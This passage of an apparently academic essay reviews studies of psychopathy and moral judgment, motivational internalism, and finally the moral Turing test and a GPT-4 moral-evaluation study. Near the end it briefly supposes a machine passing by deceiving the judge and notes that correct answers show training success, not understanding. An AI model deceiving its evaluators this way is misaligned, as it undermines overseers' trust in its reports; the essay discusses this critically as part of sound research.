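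According to the review, both factors seem to play a role. Levy is therefore right that we can't learn what someone thinks by asking him what others think. But the psychopath Levy describes has supposedly mastered the pattern of ordinary moral talk, and people with more psychopathic traits also gave somewhat different answers about society's views, possibly because people who find an act acceptable tend to assume that others do too. Public opinion is also harder to predict for a dilemma than for pulling hair, which may matter. And few of the online workers would have met the PCL-R threshold for psychopathy, so the result may not apply to prisoners.

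Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't seem to think that accurate sorting is enough to show moral understanding. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, a post on a philosophy blog, he defends treating psychopathy as a disorder of moral appreciation. A person can know that an act is wrong, in the sense of putting it in the right group, without appreciating what is so bad about it.

### Sacrifices, accidents and threats

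Other researchers have asked about the harm directly. If psychopaths have little empathy, they should be more willing than other people to push the heavyset man off the footbridge. Marshall and colleagues describe two studies of offenders that reached different results. In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser compared psychopathic offenders with other offenders and with healthy people. All three groups judged harm requiring physical contact, such as the push, to be less permissible than impersonal harm, such as throwing the switch, and the psychopaths' verdicts were similar to the other groups'. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, which is a claim about motivation as well as judgment.

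Two years later, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than other prisoners to accept impersonal sacrifices. On personal dilemmas, the effect was clearest among psychopaths with low anxiety. Koenigs's group attributed Cima's earlier result to a small sample and lenient criteria for psychopathy. That may be right, but their own study was not large either. Marshall and colleagues list 32 men for Cima's study and 48 for Koenigs's.

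The wording of the question may matter too. PsyPost's *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths* covers a more recent study of unmedicated patients whose psychopathy the researchers had confirmed with the PCL-R. The patients answered yes or no to questions that began "Would you…?" A patient could say he would do something and still think it wrong.

Judgments about accidents can show how much weight someone gives to a victim's suffering. Suppose a woman puts powder from a jar labelled "sugar" into her friend's coffee, but the powder is poison and her friend dies. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) gave cases of accidental harm to 20 psychopaths and 25 non-psychopaths, and the psychopaths judged the harm more permissible. A natural explanation is that most people are somewhat inclined to condemn the woman because her friend died, and that psychopaths are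 less so.

But the psychopaths' verdict isn't obviously a mistake. Many thoughtful people would consider what the woman knew and conclude that she did nothing wrong. The study shows that the two groups judge differently, but it can't show that the psychopaths understand less, because the question has no agreed answer.

In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015), Elise Cardinale and Abigail Marsh asked people how acceptable it is to say things that would cause someone fear or another emotion, a kind of harm that the dilemmas leave out. They also asked for moral judgments about physical harm. Psychopathic traits were more closely related to the judgments about causing fear than to those about physical harm. People with more of these traits were also less likely to identify fear as the emotion they would feel on hearing a frightening statement (r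 = −0.38), which statistically helped to account for their greater willingness to say such things to others.

This fits Turiel's idea that children learn what is wrong with a push by connecting the victim's pain with pain they have felt themselves. Someone who is seldom afraid has less experience of fear to connect with a threat. He may know as well as anyone that people object to threats, and understand from experience why they object to broken bones, but have a poor idea of what is so bad about being frightened. The evidence for this is thin, though. The study had about 40 participants from the general public, and the result linking their own fear to their moral judgments only just reached significance (p = 0.044).

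### Two ways to sacrifice one person

Guy Kahane and colleagues found evidence that people with psychopathic traits accept sacrificing one person to save others because harming someone bothers them little, rather than because they care about the people saved. In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), they measured primary psychopathy, the callous and selfish side of the condition, with statements such as "I am not concerned about the losers." People who agreed with such statements were more likely to accept the sacrifice (r = 0.29). People who accepted it were also slightly less concerned for others, though this link fell just short of statistical significance. If they had accepted it out of a goodwill that aims to save as many lives as possible, we would expect them to be more concerned for others.

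The CNI model lets researchers separate these attitudes by varying the dilemma. The letters stand for sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for inaction. In the footbridge case, a moral norm forbids the act, but the act would do more good than harm. Researchers add cases where the act would do more harm than good, and cases where a norm requires the act.

The model then treats each answer as the outcome of up to three steps. With probability C, the person goes by the consequences, and acts only if the benefits are greater. If he doesn't go by the consequences, then with probability N he follows the norm. If he does neither, then with probability I he does nothing, and otherwise he acts. In a case like the footbridge, the probability that he acts is therefore

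C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

Suppose that Leo has C = 0.5, N = 0.6 and I = 0.5, while Max has C = 0, N = 0.2 and I = 0.25. In the footbridge case, Leo acts with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, and Max with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The standard dilemma can't tell them apart. The other versions can:

| Version of the case | Leo acts | Max acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm forbids the act, benefits greater | 60% | 60% |
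| Norm forbids the act, costs greater | 10% | 60% |
| Norm requires the act, benefits greater | 90% | 80% |
| Norm requires the act, costs greater | 40% | 80% |

Leo is willing to harm someone to save others, but rarely when it would kill more people than it saves. Max is equally willing in both cases because he ignores the consequences. Someone reading only the first row would call both men utilitarian, although Max's answers have nothing to do with saving lives. The online study that compared personal with societal judgments used dilemmas of this kind, so its results don't depend on the standard case alone.

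This method's three numbers describe how a person's answers change from case to case, but they don't measure his reasons for paying attention to a norm. A man who follows norms because he fears punishment could have the same N as one who follows them out of sympathy.

### What the studies add up to

Marshall and colleagues combined the results of 23 studies with 4,376 participants to estimate how strongly psychopathy is related to unusual answers on sacrificial dilemmas and on tests of moral reasoning in Kohlberg's tradition. The weighted average correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning, though the correlation for moral reasoning was not statistically significant.

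A correlation of 0.16 is small. It means psychopathy and willingness to sacrifice someone share less than 3 per cent of their variation. If both follow a normal distribution, someone with above-average psychopathy has about a 55 per cent chance of being above average in willingness to sacrifice, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The correlation is too weak for an examiner to tell from a person's answers whether that person is a psychopath.

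Even 0.16 may exaggerate the moral deficit. Marshall and colleagues counted utilitarian answers as a sign of a deficit, though some philosophers would disagree. They also found an average correlation of 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, a difference that fell just short of significance. And the results vary so much between studies that we can't infer much about any particular group of people from the average. Kahane's group alone contributed four samples, with correlations of 0.29, 0.22, −0.05 and −0.33.

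However, the average may be low because so few of the participants were psychopaths. By Marshall and colleagues' classification, fewer than one in ten came from forensic or psychiatric settings, and most of the others were students or members of the public. The correlations did not differ significantly between types of sample, but there were so few studies of offenders that this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

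The Defining Issues Test gave a slightly clearer result. In five samples, people with more psychopathic traits gave less priority to postconventional considerations such as human rights (r = −0.22). They may not recognise the better reasons, or they may recognise them and prefer others.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire raises the same problem more sharply. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, gave it to 222 male offenders. Those with higher psychopathy scores expressed less support for preventing harm and for fairness, but not for the other three foundations. Marshall and colleagues combined these results with those of other studies and found the strongest link for harm (r = −0.26). The questionnaire only records what matters to people, although Levy describes low scores on harm and fairness as a lack of moral knowledge.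 A man who rates harm as unimportant is giving an answer close to what Levy predicts psychopaths will say when they have no reason to make a good impression.

Total psychopathy scores may hide effects that cancel each other out. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a 2021 study of offenders, total PCL-R scores had no meaningful link with moral decisions, but separate facets predicted opposite decisions. Marshall and colleagues describe a dissertation that found a similar pattern in 29 violent offenders, a sample too small to rely on. Men with stronger interpersonal and antisocial traits appealed to advanced moral reasons less often, while men with greater emotional deficits did so more often. In the forced-choice study, however, emotional deficits went with worse performance. If all these findings are real, a callous man may be good at citing principles but poor at telling which acts hurt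 people.

The main analysis by Marshall and colleagues did not cover the moral/conventional task, so we can't use it to judge whether Blair was right. A later review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths (2020) covered 25 years of research on clinically diagnosed psychopaths. According to Sackris, they concluded that psychopaths appear to be as capable as controls of making moral judgments. Sackris adds that every attempt to replicate Blair's 1995 result has failed.

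Sackris cites five studies as failed replications, which makes the case against Blair sound stronger than it is. The 2012 study by Aharoni's group used a forced choice, which prevents the mistake that Blair's patients made. Cima's group used sacrificial dilemmas. Sackris himself says that a 1997 study by Blair measured how prisoners' skin responded to pictures of crying faces. None of these three studies repeated Blair's procedure and got a different result.

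Another study on the list, by Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam (2010), partly supports Blair. They gave the moral/conventional task to 115 adolescent male offenders. Boys with high psychopathy scores distinguished the two kinds of act as well as the others did while the rule was in force, but less well when the researchers changed the rule, which is the step that separates Ruth from Sam. They also tended to think both kinds of act more permissible than boys with low scores did, so they don't seem to have been pretending to be strict. Levy describes the replications as partial support for Blair, which is fairer than saying that they all failed.

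Psychopaths also gave unusual verdicts in a study by Samantha Fede and colleagues (2016), which Sackris mentions. They read words for acts such as stealing and euthanasia, rated each act as wrong or not wrong, and were more likely than others to rate wrong acts as not wrong. But some of these acts are controversial, and a person can approve of euthanasia without having a moral deficit.

Sackris thinks researchers keep getting weak and inconsistent results because there is no separate capacity for moral judgment that psychopathy could damage. In his view, people judge moral questions with the same general abilities they use for everything else, so if psychopaths had lost the emotions these abilities require, they should also have trouble choosing clothes or deciding what to eat. This doesn't follow, because someone could lack distress at other people's fear and still have strong feelings about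 food. Lacking that distress would affect judgments about threats much more than judgments about food. Sackris gives a good reason not to expect psychopaths to fail every moral test, but they could still fail the ones that depend on feelings they lack.

*Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits could accurately tell moral rules from social ones, but their moral views were unusual in more respects than those of psychopathic adults. The article suggests that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults get better at presenting themselves well. Researchers could test the second idea by giving adult prisoners the same questions twice, once with a promise of anonymity and once with a warning that staff will read the answers. If the prisoners' answers are more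 conventional when they expect staff to read them, at least part of the apparent maturity is impression management.

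## Does judging that harm is wrong lead people to avoid it?

Most people sometimes do things they believe are wrong. When a psychopathic prisoner condemns violence and then attacks someone, we can't tell how unusual he is unless we know how much ordinary people's behavior differs from their stated moral judgments. Researchers need the same baseline when they compare a language model's moral judgments with its behavior.

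### Other people's pain and one's own money

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people a chance to profit from someone else's pain. Each participant met a second volunteer, who was secretly working with the researchers, felt a mild sample shock, and then went to another room with a £20 note. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken the shock the other volunteer would receive. Spending the full £1 cancelled the shock, and spending nothing left it at its strongest. Participants kept whatever they didn't spend, and a random draw at the end could multiply it by up to ten. They watched the other volunteer's hand react on what appeared to be a live video link but was a recording.

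Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, while the people in the real situation kept £12.52. Only 7 per cent of the readers said they would keep any money, but everyone in the real situation kept some. Yet when the researchers described the task to a further 88 people, 74 per cent predicted that participants would do less harm if the shocks were real.

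Hypocrisy may not explain all of this gap. The readers faced something close to a single choice between keeping the money and sparing the other volunteer, whereas the people in the real situation could compromise in every round. The researchers also didn't ask either group whether keeping the money was wrong. A participant who kept £12 may have thought that a possible £120 justified some painful but harmless shocks.

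In a second study, the researchers made the imaginary version more lifelike in steps. One group read a longer description. Another worked through all 20 rounds on a computer, and a third also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money with each step, and the last group kept about as much as those who had played for real money. That group had only 15 members, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it suggests that a short story gives misleading results mainly because it leaves out so much. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that readers of a bare description rely on the rule against hurting people because imaginary money doesn't tempt them much.

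A test's predictive validity depends on whether the people who score higher also behave better, so a gap between averages doesn't prove that it is poor. Suppose three people say they would keep £0, £1 and £3, and then keep £11, £12 and £14. All three were wrong by £11, but their answers put them in the right order, and the correlation is perfect. FeldmanHall and colleagues couldn't calculate such a correlation because different people took part in the imagined and real versions. The short description would have made a poor test anyway, because nearly everyone gave the same answer to it, which couldn't have identified who would take the most money.

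### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas predict what they do. Students first read ten stories and rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it would be in each to sacrifice one person for several. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse, both wired to an electroshock machine. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students rated the same ten stories and then only imagined the scene with the mice.

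In the laboratory, 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent said they would when they imagined the choice. The earlier ratings predicted the imagined choice, with each extra point on the scale multiplying the odds of pressing by 2.14. That would raise an average student's chance of pressing from 66 to about 81 per cent. The ratings didn't reliably predict the real choice. Each extra point multiplied the odds by 1.35, which would raise the chance from 84 to about 88 per cent, but this effect could easily have been due to luck (p = 0.41). Psychopathic traits and concern for others didn't predict the real choice either.

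Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that readers were likely to misinterpret this. The ratings' link with imagined behaviour was statistically significant and their link with real behaviour wasn't, but that doesn't mean the two links differ significantly. When Evans and Brandt compared them directly, the difference could well have been due to chance (p = 0.32). In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point and said that the study was far too small for this comparison. They added that it had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a link with real behaviour as strong as the one they found with imagined behaviour. So the ratings probably don't predict real choices as well as they predict imagined ones, but they may predict them a little.

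Colman, Gold and Pulford also object in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the experiment changed the victims to mice and the harm to electric shock. But if those changes fully explained why the ratings failed to predict the real choice, the ratings should also have failed to predict the imagined choice about mice, and they did predict it. I worry more about whether the students believed what they saw.

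The students told the researchers afterwards that they had been, on average, 55 per cent sure that no mouse would get a shock. Only 12 had been completely sure, and leaving them out made no difference to the results. But a student who half expects nothing to happen isn't making quite the choice the researchers intended.

Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene argued more broadly that psychologists mainly use these dilemmas to learn why people treat one case differently from another, such as the switch and the push, and not to sort people into types. Bostyn and Roets also replied to this point. Plunkett and Greene seem right, because a set of stories can show what people in general respond to even if it can't predict what any one of them will do.

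Researchers have since run the experiment with human victims and real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports on 794 participants who either let two people receive a painful but safe shock or redirected it to a third person. According to its abstract, answers to the traditional dilemmas moderately predicted the real choices. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) used other people's payoffs instead of shocks, and found that hypothetical choices from four to five years earlier still helped to predict what participants did. These studies suggest that answers to dilemmas predict real choices, but only weakly.

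One reason is that a single act is hard to predict. Participants in the human experiment faced the same choice twice, and about a third of them switched. Bostyn writes that knowing someone's first choice didn't help predict the second. That is possible even though most people didn't switch. If four in five people press the button each time, whatever they did before, 32 per cent will switch (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If people's real choices don't predict their next ones, we shouldn't expect a questionnaire to.

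Most of those who switched wanted to spread the pain between people. Somebody had already been hurt by the second round, which is a good reason to spare that person, and Ruth might well have switched too. An examiner would be wrong to count this as a failure to act on one's principles, because the case had changed.

People's judgments can also change when a situation becomes real. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, researchers asked whether someone in a small game show should press a button, and varied whether that person was a player or a member of the audience. The person's role shifted answers one way when people read about the game and the opposite way when the researchers staged it. Someone who acts against the answer she gave on a questionnaire may therefore be acting on a new judgment. To find out whether people act against their judgment, researchers have to ask for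 that judgment at the time of the action.

### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?"

Some researchers think psychopathy affects what people would do more than what they judge to be right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 French students ten sacrificial dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and the student can divert them into a room where one patient is sleeping. The students said whether this was acceptable and whether they would do it, then filled in a questionnaire about psychopathic traits.

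The researchers calculated how well each factor predicted a "yes" to each question. A positive coefficient means that the factor made a "yes" more likely:

| Factor | "Is it acceptable?" | "Would you do it?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All psychopathic traits | 0.01 (p = 0.945) | 0.19 (p = 0.048) |
| Callous and manipulative traits | 0.09 (p = 0.601) | 0.40 (p = 0.029) |
| Victim is a relative | −0.08 (p = 0.470) | −1.11 (p < 0.001) |

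The 0.40 means that with ten more points for callous and manipulative traits, the odds of a student saying she would do it were about 1.5 times as high. The same increase barely affected whether she called it acceptable. Tassy and colleagues conclude that psychopathic traits alter choice but not judgment. They think this explains why Cima's group, who asked what was moral, found nothing unusual in psychopathic offenders' answers, while Koenigs's group, who asked "Would you…?", found a difference.

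The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Of the 102 students, 91 were women, and few if any would have met the threshold for psychopathy. The study also didn't observe any actual behavior, and the result for all psychopathic traits was only just significant. Tassy and colleagues also make the mistake that Evans and Brandt found in the mouse study. They report one significant coefficient and one that isn't, but don't test the difference between them. If the estimates of 0.40 and 0.09 were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five. A test that accounted for the same students answering both questions might give a clearer answer.

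The last row of the table is more convincing. Students found it about as acceptable to sacrifice a cousin as a stranger, but were much less willing to sacrifice the cousin. So the two questions measure different things, and the answers can differ even in people with no unusual traits. These students weren't necessarily acting against their judgment, because someone can think an act is acceptable and still decline to do it. The pattern that matters for psychopathy is judging an act unacceptable but being willing to do it, and the coefficients don't show how many students answered that way.

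Later results don't fit the theory well. *Rational, emotional, or both?* put both questions to 60 offenders, half of whom scored at least 25 on the PCL-R. In the standard version of the dilemmas, total psychopathy scores predicted neither answer. The offenders' ratings of how acceptable a sacrifice was and how likely they would be to make it correlated at 0.89, which leaves little room for a gap between the two. *Moral identity in psychopathy* (Glenn, Koleva and colleagues, 2010) asked 214 visitors to a research website whether sacrifices were "morally appropriate". Those with more psychopathic traits said yes more often, although Tassy's account predicts no difference on that question.

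Glenn and colleagues focused mainly on moral identity, which is how much being honest, kind or fair matters to a person's sense of who they are. They suspected that it motivates people, because people want to act in line with how they see themselves. Visitors with more psychopathic traits had a much weaker moral identity (β = −0.57, where 0 means no relationship). In an earlier sample, these traits had no overall link with how much people valued being funny, logical or energetic. Unusual moral verdicts didn't explain the weaker moral identity, since β was still −0.54 after accounting for them.

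This would explain how someone could judge as other people do and behave much worse. But Glenn and colleagues didn't measure behaviour, and they relied on earlier work for the claim that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong in straightforward cases. Their two questionnaires also overlap, because someone who agrees that he isn't concerned about the losers has more or less said that being caring isn't central to who he is. In the mouse experiment, Bostyn and colleagues used one of the same moral identity scales, and it didn't predict who pressed the button. That is only weak evidence against the theory, because the students had nothing to gain by choosing badly.

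### Brain damage in adults and in infants

Some people can no longer run their lives sensibly after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps feelings guide decisions. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, a married and successful accountant who had a brain tumour removed at 35. Afterwards he was still highly intelligent, but he lost his savings in a reckless business venture, couldn't keep a job, divorced twice, and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner.

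EVR could still reason about morality. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him Kohlberg's interview, he scored between the conventional and postconventional levels, at least as high as most adults. But patients like him judge some cases differently from other people. In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues found that six patients with damage to this region were unusually willing to accept sacrifices like pushing the man off the footbridge. The patients gave ordinary answers about the switch and about acts that nearly everyone condemns.

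The outcome is different when the damage comes early in life. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and others described two young adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. Both had lied, stolen and been violent, and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they reasoned about moral dilemmas at Kohlberg's preconventional level, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared larger groups and found that patients with early damage were more likely than other people to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. Patients injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as other people did.

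This fits the idea, which Blair and Turiel hold in different forms, that children learn what is wrong with harm partly through their reactions to other people's distress. EVR had 35 years to learn this before the injury, while someone injured as a baby may never have acquired the understanding that EVR kept. But patients injured that early are rare, their injuries differ in size and position, and children with brain damage often have trouble at school and at home that could also affect their moral development. If the idea is right, an adult with EVR's injury is a poor model for psychopathy, because the signs of psychopathy usually appear in childhood and a psychopath may have lacked the relevant feelings when he needed them to learn.

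### Can a sincere judgment leave someone unmoved?

EVR and the psychopathic prisoner both seem to make moral judgments that don't motivate them. Motivational internalists have to deny this, because they hold that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation. Externalists think motivation comes from something else, such as sympathy or a desire to be good, which a person may lack.

Michael Smith defends internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Suppose Ruth has always thought that teasing is harmless, and a friend convinces her that it is wrong. If she is a good person with a reasonably strong will, she will now be less inclined to tease. Smith asks why her motivation follows her judgment so reliably. An internalist can say that moral judgments by their nature motivate rational people. Smith thinks an externalist, who denies this, has to say that Ruth stops teasing to satisfy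 a general desire to do whatever is right. He objects that good people care directly about the child they might humiliate, and he calls it a fetish to care only about doing the right thing as such. He concludes that internalism explains good people better.

An externalist can reply that Ruth may care about both. Before she made up her mind, she wanted to know whether teasing was wrong so that she could stop if it was. That is a desire to do what is right, and it isn't odd.

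In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink argues for externalism using a different kind of amoralist from Levy's. Levy's amoralist uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, whereas Brink's means the same by it as everyone else does, judges that hitting is wrong, and doesn't care. Brink argues that we can coherently imagine such a person, and that if internalism were true, we couldn't, any more than we can imagine a married bachelor. He concludes that internalism is false.

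Internalists usually attack the first premise with an idea from R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952), that people sometimes use moral words as if they were in inverted commas. A teenager who says it would be "wrong" to wear jeans to his grandmother's party may only mean that his family would disapprove. If the amoralist uses "wrong" this way, then like Nina he reports other people's judgments and makes none himself, so he isn't a counterexample.

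Brink thinks this reply doesn't cover every case. An amoralist might conclude that eating meat is wrong although everyone around him approves of it, and go on eating it without a qualm. He can't simply be reporting their opinion. But an internalist can say that the amoralist is working out what follows from their principles, just as Nina could with the imaginary twins. It is hard to see what would persuade either side.

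Adina Roskies tried to replace the imaginary amoralist with a real one. In a 2003 paper, she argued from patients like EVR:

- They make sincere moral judgments, since they learned the moral words before their injury, still use them normally and reason well.
- They aren't motivated by these judgments, as we can see from how they live and from the absence of the bodily reactions that other people have to emotionally charged pictures.
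- So a person can make a sincere moral judgment without being motivated by it, and internalism is false.

Critics have attacked both premises. Michael Cholbi replied that we attribute beliefs to people partly because of how they act, so evidence that these patients aren't motivated is also evidence that they don't believe what they say. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine objected that the tests mostly ask what somebody else should do in a story. Internalism concerns a person's judgments about what she herself ought to do here and now, and nobody had shown that the patients make those judgments normally. Kennett and Fine also doubted that a missing bodily reaction to a picture proves a lack of motivation. EVR's record supports their caution, since his known failures mostly involved money, work and restaurants, and he seems to have had trouble acting on decisions of every kind.

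Smith can also reply that his version of internalism allows exceptions. It holds that someone who judges an act to be right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, as a severely depressed person might be. EVR could easily count as irrational in this sense. Roskies answers that the exception threatens to make internalism empty. If the only sign of a person's irrationality is that his moral judgments don't motivate him, no evidence could count against the theory. This is a good objection to an internalist who has no other evidence of irrationality, but EVR's hours of indecision about dinner are independent evidence that something was wrong with his practical reasoning.

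### Arguments from psychopaths

Moral rationalism holds that morality rests on reason, so a rational person who judges an act to be wrong will be motivated not to do it. Shaun Nichols used psychopaths to argue against this view in 2002. A psychopath is harder to dismiss as irrational if he plans a fraud carefully. Some rationalists say that the link between judgment and motivation is part of what we ordinarily mean by a moral judgment. Nichols asked students about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most said that he really did understand that it was wrong. If these rationalists were right about our ordinary concept, the students should have found this incoherent.

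Nichols's second argument is that moral judgment depends on emotion as well as reason. If it came from reason alone, people with defective moral judgment should also have defective reason. Psychopaths have defective moral judgment, according to Blair's results with the moral/conventional task, but they don't seem to reason worse than four-year-olds, who pass the task. The weak point is the claim about psychopaths' moral judgment, because the evidence since Blair's first study has been mixed. Heidi Maibom has also challenged the claim about their reasoning, arguing that psychopaths do have trouble with practical reason, for example in attending to the consequences of their actions and changing course after a punishment.

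Nichols's students thought that a psychopath could understand that hurting people is wrong, but in his second argument Nichols says that psychopaths are bad at judging whether it is wrong. These claims are compatible because the students were describing what they could imagine, not actual patients. Still, the claims show how easily the same prisoners can be used as examples of intact moral judgment in one argument and damaged moral judgment in another.

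In *Psychopathy and Internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar argues that both sides decide whether psychopaths make moral judgments by using a standard that assumes their own theory. He proposes a neutral standard based on the features that people typically attribute to moral rules: they are serious, apply generally, don't depend on authority and are objective. By this standard, Kumar thinks, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is damaged but not entirely absent. He concludes that they aren't counterexamples to internalism, which is about people who do make moral judgments. He still thinks psychopathy is a problem for internalists, because their theory doesn't explain why psychopaths have the particular deficits they do.

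Kumar's middle position is the most believable of these because it fits the small and uneven differences between psychopaths and other people better than a simple yes or no. But his standard draws on the moral/conventional task, and it is unclear how psychopaths perform on that task, so it is also unclear how well they meet his standard.

Each camp can describe the main observations in its own terms:

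| Observation | Internalist | Externalist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People keep £12.52 of £20 while someone gets shocks | Their judgment moved them to give up £7.48, but the money moved them more | They gave up £7.48 because they happen to care about other people's pain |
| A prisoner says that hitting is wrong, then hits someone without a qualm | He only means that other people call it wrong | He judges that it is wrong and doesn't care |
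| EVR reasons well about Heinz but lives badly | He doesn't make normal judgments about his own choices, or he is practically irrational | He has kept his moral judgment and lost the motivation |

Asking the prisoner more questions wouldn't settle the dispute. If he insists that he really thinks hitting is wrong, the internalist can again reply that he means only that other people call it wrong. The two camps agree about what he says and does but disagree about whether to call his statement a moral judgment. An examiner can leave that question open and still ask which abilities the prisoner has and which he lacks.

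### Knowing and not caring

Cima's group proposed that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. To show that this explains their behaviour, researchers need evidence of both the knowledge and the indifference. They can't infer the indifference from the crimes alone, because two other explanations fit the crimes equally well. A psychopath may only partly understand what is wrong with harm, or he may understand and care but have too little self-control to stop himself.

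Partial understanding should show up in cases where the reasons change. An examiner could ask about the boxing lesson, where the usual reason against hitting doesn't apply, and about the girl whose illness makes every voice painful, where there is a new reason that no school rule mentions. The examiner could promise anonymity and pay for each answer that matches what careful judges say. A man who understands but doesn't care would then have a selfish reason to use what he knows, so he should do as well as other people of his intelligence. Payment won't much help a man who only partly understands, and his mistakes might cluster around harms he has seldom felt himself, such as fear.

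To test for weak self-control, researchers could adapt the £20 experiment by asking prisoners to decide a week ahead how much they will spend to protect the other volunteer, then letting them change their minds once the money is in front of them. A man who cares but can't resist temptation should make a generous plan and then abandon it. He might accept an offer to make the plan binding. A man who doesn't care should plan to keep the £20 from the start. The total PCL-R score is little use for this test because it includes points for impulsiveness as well as callousness. Researchers would need to check whether, among equally impulsive men, those with higher scores on the affective facet made more selfish plans.

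If someone answered the changed cases well and also decided calmly, a week ahead, to let a stranger suffer the shocks, that would be strong evidence for the thesis. Neither result would be enough alone, because someone who cares a great deal could also give good answers, and someone who doesn't grasp what the shocks are like could make the same decision.

A fourth possibility is that psychopaths care a little about other people but don't notice what they feel. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes research in which psychopaths were good at working out what others think or feel when the task required it, but bad at doing so spontaneously. The study also tested a version of this idea. After some dilemmas, the offenders looked at two distressed faces and guessed whether their victim was a man or a woman. After others, they had to say which emotion they had probably caused. Men with more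 antisocial traits found sacrifices less acceptable when they had to name the emotion than when they guessed the victim's sex (β = −0.40, p = 0.022). What they said they would do didn't change significantly, and the researchers made so many comparisons that the difference in acceptability could be a fluke.

A version of the £20 experiment would be a better test. Before each round, the researchers could ask half the prisoners what the other volunteer is feeling and ask the rest an irrelevant question. If the first group spends more to stop the shocks, at least some of these men care about the other volunteer but weren't thinking about that person before they were asked.

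## What does it show when a language model gives the right moral answer?

Paying a prisoner for each answer that careful judges would give encourages him to use everything he knows about what people call wrong. A language model gets similar encouragement before anyone tests it, because both stages of its training reward answers that people would give or approve of. A correct moral answer therefore shows that the training worked, but not what the model learned in order to give that answer.

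### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by conversation. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral version, in which the judge asks only about right and wrong. They thought a machine that passed would be morally intelligent by at least some definitions.

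Nina would do very well on this test, because the machine only has to say what a person would say. The test also sets no moral standard for the person, so if a psychopathic prisoner took the human's place, a machine that talked just like him would pass. Arnold and Scheutz objected in 2016 that imitation is the wrong basis for a moral test, because a system can imitate people by deceiving the judge and may reason badly while doing so. They wanted designers to build systems whose reasoning other people can check.

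In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, Thomas and Hussain (2023) object that the test covers only talk. Somebody can correctly say that helping a neighbour is good yet never help anyone. In a second version from Allen's group, the judge reads descriptions of what the person and the machine did, but Thomas and Hussain reply that describing an act isn't the same as performing it.

A machine could also fail by answering too well, because the judge may spot it if it never makes a feeble excuse. Allen's group therefore added a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

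### What readers approve of

Eyal Aharoni, who had helped design the forced-choice test for prisoners, later tried both versions on GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's most capable model. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used ten short descriptions of people breaking a moral rule or a convention, such as a man holding a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs, or somebody wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 and 68 students on an introductory philosophy course wrote a few sentences on why each act was or wasn't wrong. The researchers picked the best student answer to each question but used GPT-4's first answer.

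Next, 286 American adults compared the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They judged GPT-4's answer more intelligent in about three more pairs than the student's. They also agreed with it in about two more pairs and thought its author more virtuous in about one more. The two did equally well on compassion. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The typical participant got seven out of ten right, so GPT-4 failed the original test, although it had passed the comparative one.

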